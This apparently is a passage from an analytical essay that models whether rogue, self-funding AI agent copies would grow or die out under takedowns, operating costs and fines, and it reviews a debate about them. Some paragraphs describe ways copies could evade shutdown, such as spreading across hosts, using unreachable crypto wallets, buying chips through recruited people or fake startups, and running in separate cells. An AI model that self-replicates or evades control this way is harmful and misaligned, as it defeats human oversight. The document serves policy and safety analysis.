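$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{spawn}}$ is the number of working copies that each copy starts per day, and $\lambda_{\text{takedown}}$ is the share of copies that others shut down per day. This condition is equivalent to the one for copies on stolen hardware, $aT > 1$, because copies that last $T$ days on average disappear at a rate of $1/T$ per day. It also applies to copies that pay their rent.

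Suppose each copy starts another every 20 days, a rate of 0.05 per day. If hosts and police take 25 days on average to shut a copy down, the takedown rate is 0.04 per day, and the number of copies doubles about every 70 days. If they take 16 days, the takedown rate is 0.0625 and the number falls, but 100 copies would still take about a year to fall to one. A campaign against copies might therefore be succeeding for months while many were still running.

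The condition also doesn't guarantee that a line survives. If copying and removal happen at random at these rates, a line that starts with a single copy dies out with probability

$$\frac{\lambda_{\text{takedown}}}{\lambda_{\text{spawn}}}$$

If copies are shut down at a rate of 0.04 and reproduce at a rate of 0.05, a population that starts from one copy has an 80% chance of dying out, because the first copy often gets shut down before it has reproduced much. If the population starts from ten copies, the chance is only about 11%. Early action is therefore much more effective than the same effort later.

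Real takedowns won't be independent of each other. A hundred copies on one account all stop when the host closes the account, which is why Qu and colleagues expect lasting agents to spread across several hosts and countries. But even after every running copy is removed, the agent can return if someone has a stored copy and is willing to run it.

Operating costs also affect whether authorities can remove copies faster than they multiply. If a copy saves $5 a day after expenses and needs $300 to set up another, it can make a new copy at most once every 60 days, so the number of copies falls if authorities remove them within 60 days on average. If cheaper compute doubles the savings to $10 a day, authorities have only 30 days. Even modest operating costs can therefore make a slow legal system effective, because they slow copying and give authorities more time to remove each copy.

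### Fewer copies or none

Qu and colleagues conclude that central control by governments and cloud companies can affect how common self-funding agents are, but not whether they exist. They reason that agents can spread across providers and countries, and that agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets depend less on any one sponsor.

Their own condition suggests that this is too strong. If control makes the takedown rate higher than the copying rate, a line of copies shrinks and eventually dies out. Control would then decide whether that line exists. What could save their conclusion is a steady supply of new launches. If people launch $v$ new agents per day, the number settles at an average of

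$$N = \frac{v}{\lambda_{\text{takedown}} - \lambda_{\text{spawn}}}$$

With the higher takedown rate in the example and one launch every ten days, about eight copies would be running at any time. The authorities would be shrinking every line of copies, but new launches would keep the total from reaching zero.

The claim is probably right for agents that use open-weight models, since anyone with the weights can launch another. It is weaker for agents that need a closed model, because if no outsider has the weights, the developer can cut off every agent and no one else can relaunch them. The claim also concerns agents that fund themselves. There are no verified reports of such agents, which suggests that law isn't the main thing holding them back at present.

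One critic in the online debate about Segerie's essay drew a similar distinction. The critic thought that rogue copies would live on the fringes of society, fending off attempts to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less compute. Any group of copies that spent a lot of money would also have to deceive the police. The critic added that more copies would be easier to detect, and that it would be easier to stop them from paying for compute than from making money through crime.

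A defender of Segerie's concern replied that AI agents could get chips in many ways. They might recruit people to buy gaming cards in shops, set up fake startups to order data-centre chips, or install hardware in ordinary office buildings. If they worked in dozens or hundreds of separate cells, finding one wouldn't lead to the rest. The defender compared this to the difficulty governments have in completely eliminating insurgent groups and hacker networks.

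The defender conceded, though, that the world could probably shut rogue copies out of most of the chip supply, and that the copies' position would get worse as manufacturers handled newer chips more carefully. The defender claimed only that removing every copy might be very hard, not that the copies could get even 5% of all GPUs. By Guan and colleagues' figures, 5% would be roughly 600,000 to 950,000 of Nvidia's data-centre chips, and 0.1% would still be at least 12,000.

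Larger copies would be easier to find than smaller ones. Participants estimated that a frontier model might take up 5 terabytes, which would need eight or more servers with eight H100s each. One calculated that an ordinary data-centre connection between the servers would probably be just fast enough to run the model. Renting eight of these servers costs nearly $7,000 a day at Nebius prices, which is far more noticeable than buying a gaming card to run a small model. Legal controls may therefore work better against the most capable copies than against small ones.

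Another participant expected ordinary companies to leave rogue copies little income. With free entry into markets, the companies' own AI agents would compete away almost all the profit, and a rogue copy would have to compete with them while also hiding. This would reduce the number of copies that support themselves honestly, but it wouldn't affect those that rely on fraud or stolen compute.

The harm from a few surviving copies depends on what they can do. Eight copies committing fraud would add little to existing crime. Qu and colleagues point out that early computer viruses and botnets, networks of hijacked computers, were also rare at first but still had lasting effects. If one copy could cause a catastrophe, reducing the number from a million to eight would help much less than it would with fraud.

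### Adding the expected penalty to the operating cost

If breaking a rule brings a fine $F$ with probability $p$ each year, it adds $pF$ to the expected yearly operating cost. In a hypothetical case, a server rented at $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year. A 5% chance each year of a $100,000 fine adds an expected $5,000, or 29%.

An expected penalty of $5,000 a year could be enough to stop a crime that makes little profit. A copy that takes $60 a day from fraud victims brings in $21,900 a year, leaving $4,380 after server rent. The expected penalty would turn that profit into a loss of $620. A copy earning money legally on the same server would not face the penalty, but a compute tax of $5,000 a year would raise costs for both copies.

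A fine deters less when it is delayed. If the operator pays it five years later and discounts future losses by 10% a year, it adds only about $3,100 to the cost of the fraud, which is then profitable again.

The calculation fails completely when there is nothing to seize. A court can collect no more than the operator's reachable assets, $A$, so the yearly cost is really

$$c + p\min(F, A)$$

An operator with $2,000 in a bank account faces an expected loss of $100 a year, or 0.6% of the rent. For an agent with no known owner and a wallet that no court can open, $A$ is zero, so the penalty adds nothing even if the official fine $F$ is raised to $10 million. Prison can deter a human with no money, but only if the police can find them.

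An operator with nothing to lose from a fine still loses money when its server is shut down. If each shutdown costs a month's prepaid rent, or $1,460, a 5% yearly chance of one adds only $73 to the expected yearly cost. Twelve shutdowns a year would add $17,520, doubling the yearly cost. Frequent takedowns are more useful than heavy fines against these operators, but they again depend on hosts that notice and cooperate.

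Penalties also matter more relative to rent as compute gets cheaper. At 20 cents an hour, the server would cost $1,752 a year, and the same expected penalty of $5,000 would be nearly three times the rent.

### Cost and legal control compared

| | Operating cost | Legal control |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Whoever pays for the compute, in any country, including an agent with no owner | People and companies that authorities can identify and reach |
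| What escapes it | Copies on stolen compute, copies with a generous sponsor, and copies that earn more than they cost | Published weights, smuggled chips, hosts that don't check customers, and owners who are anonymous or have nothing to seize |
| How it changes over time | Loosens as models become more efficient; can tighten when chips are scarce | Changes when governments pass, repeal or neglect rules; a fixed fine grows in importance as compute gets cheaper |
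| Whether it can target harm | No, because it stops unprofitable copies whether or not they are harmful | Yes, if the rule is about harm and someone can detect it; current chip controls mostly target countries |
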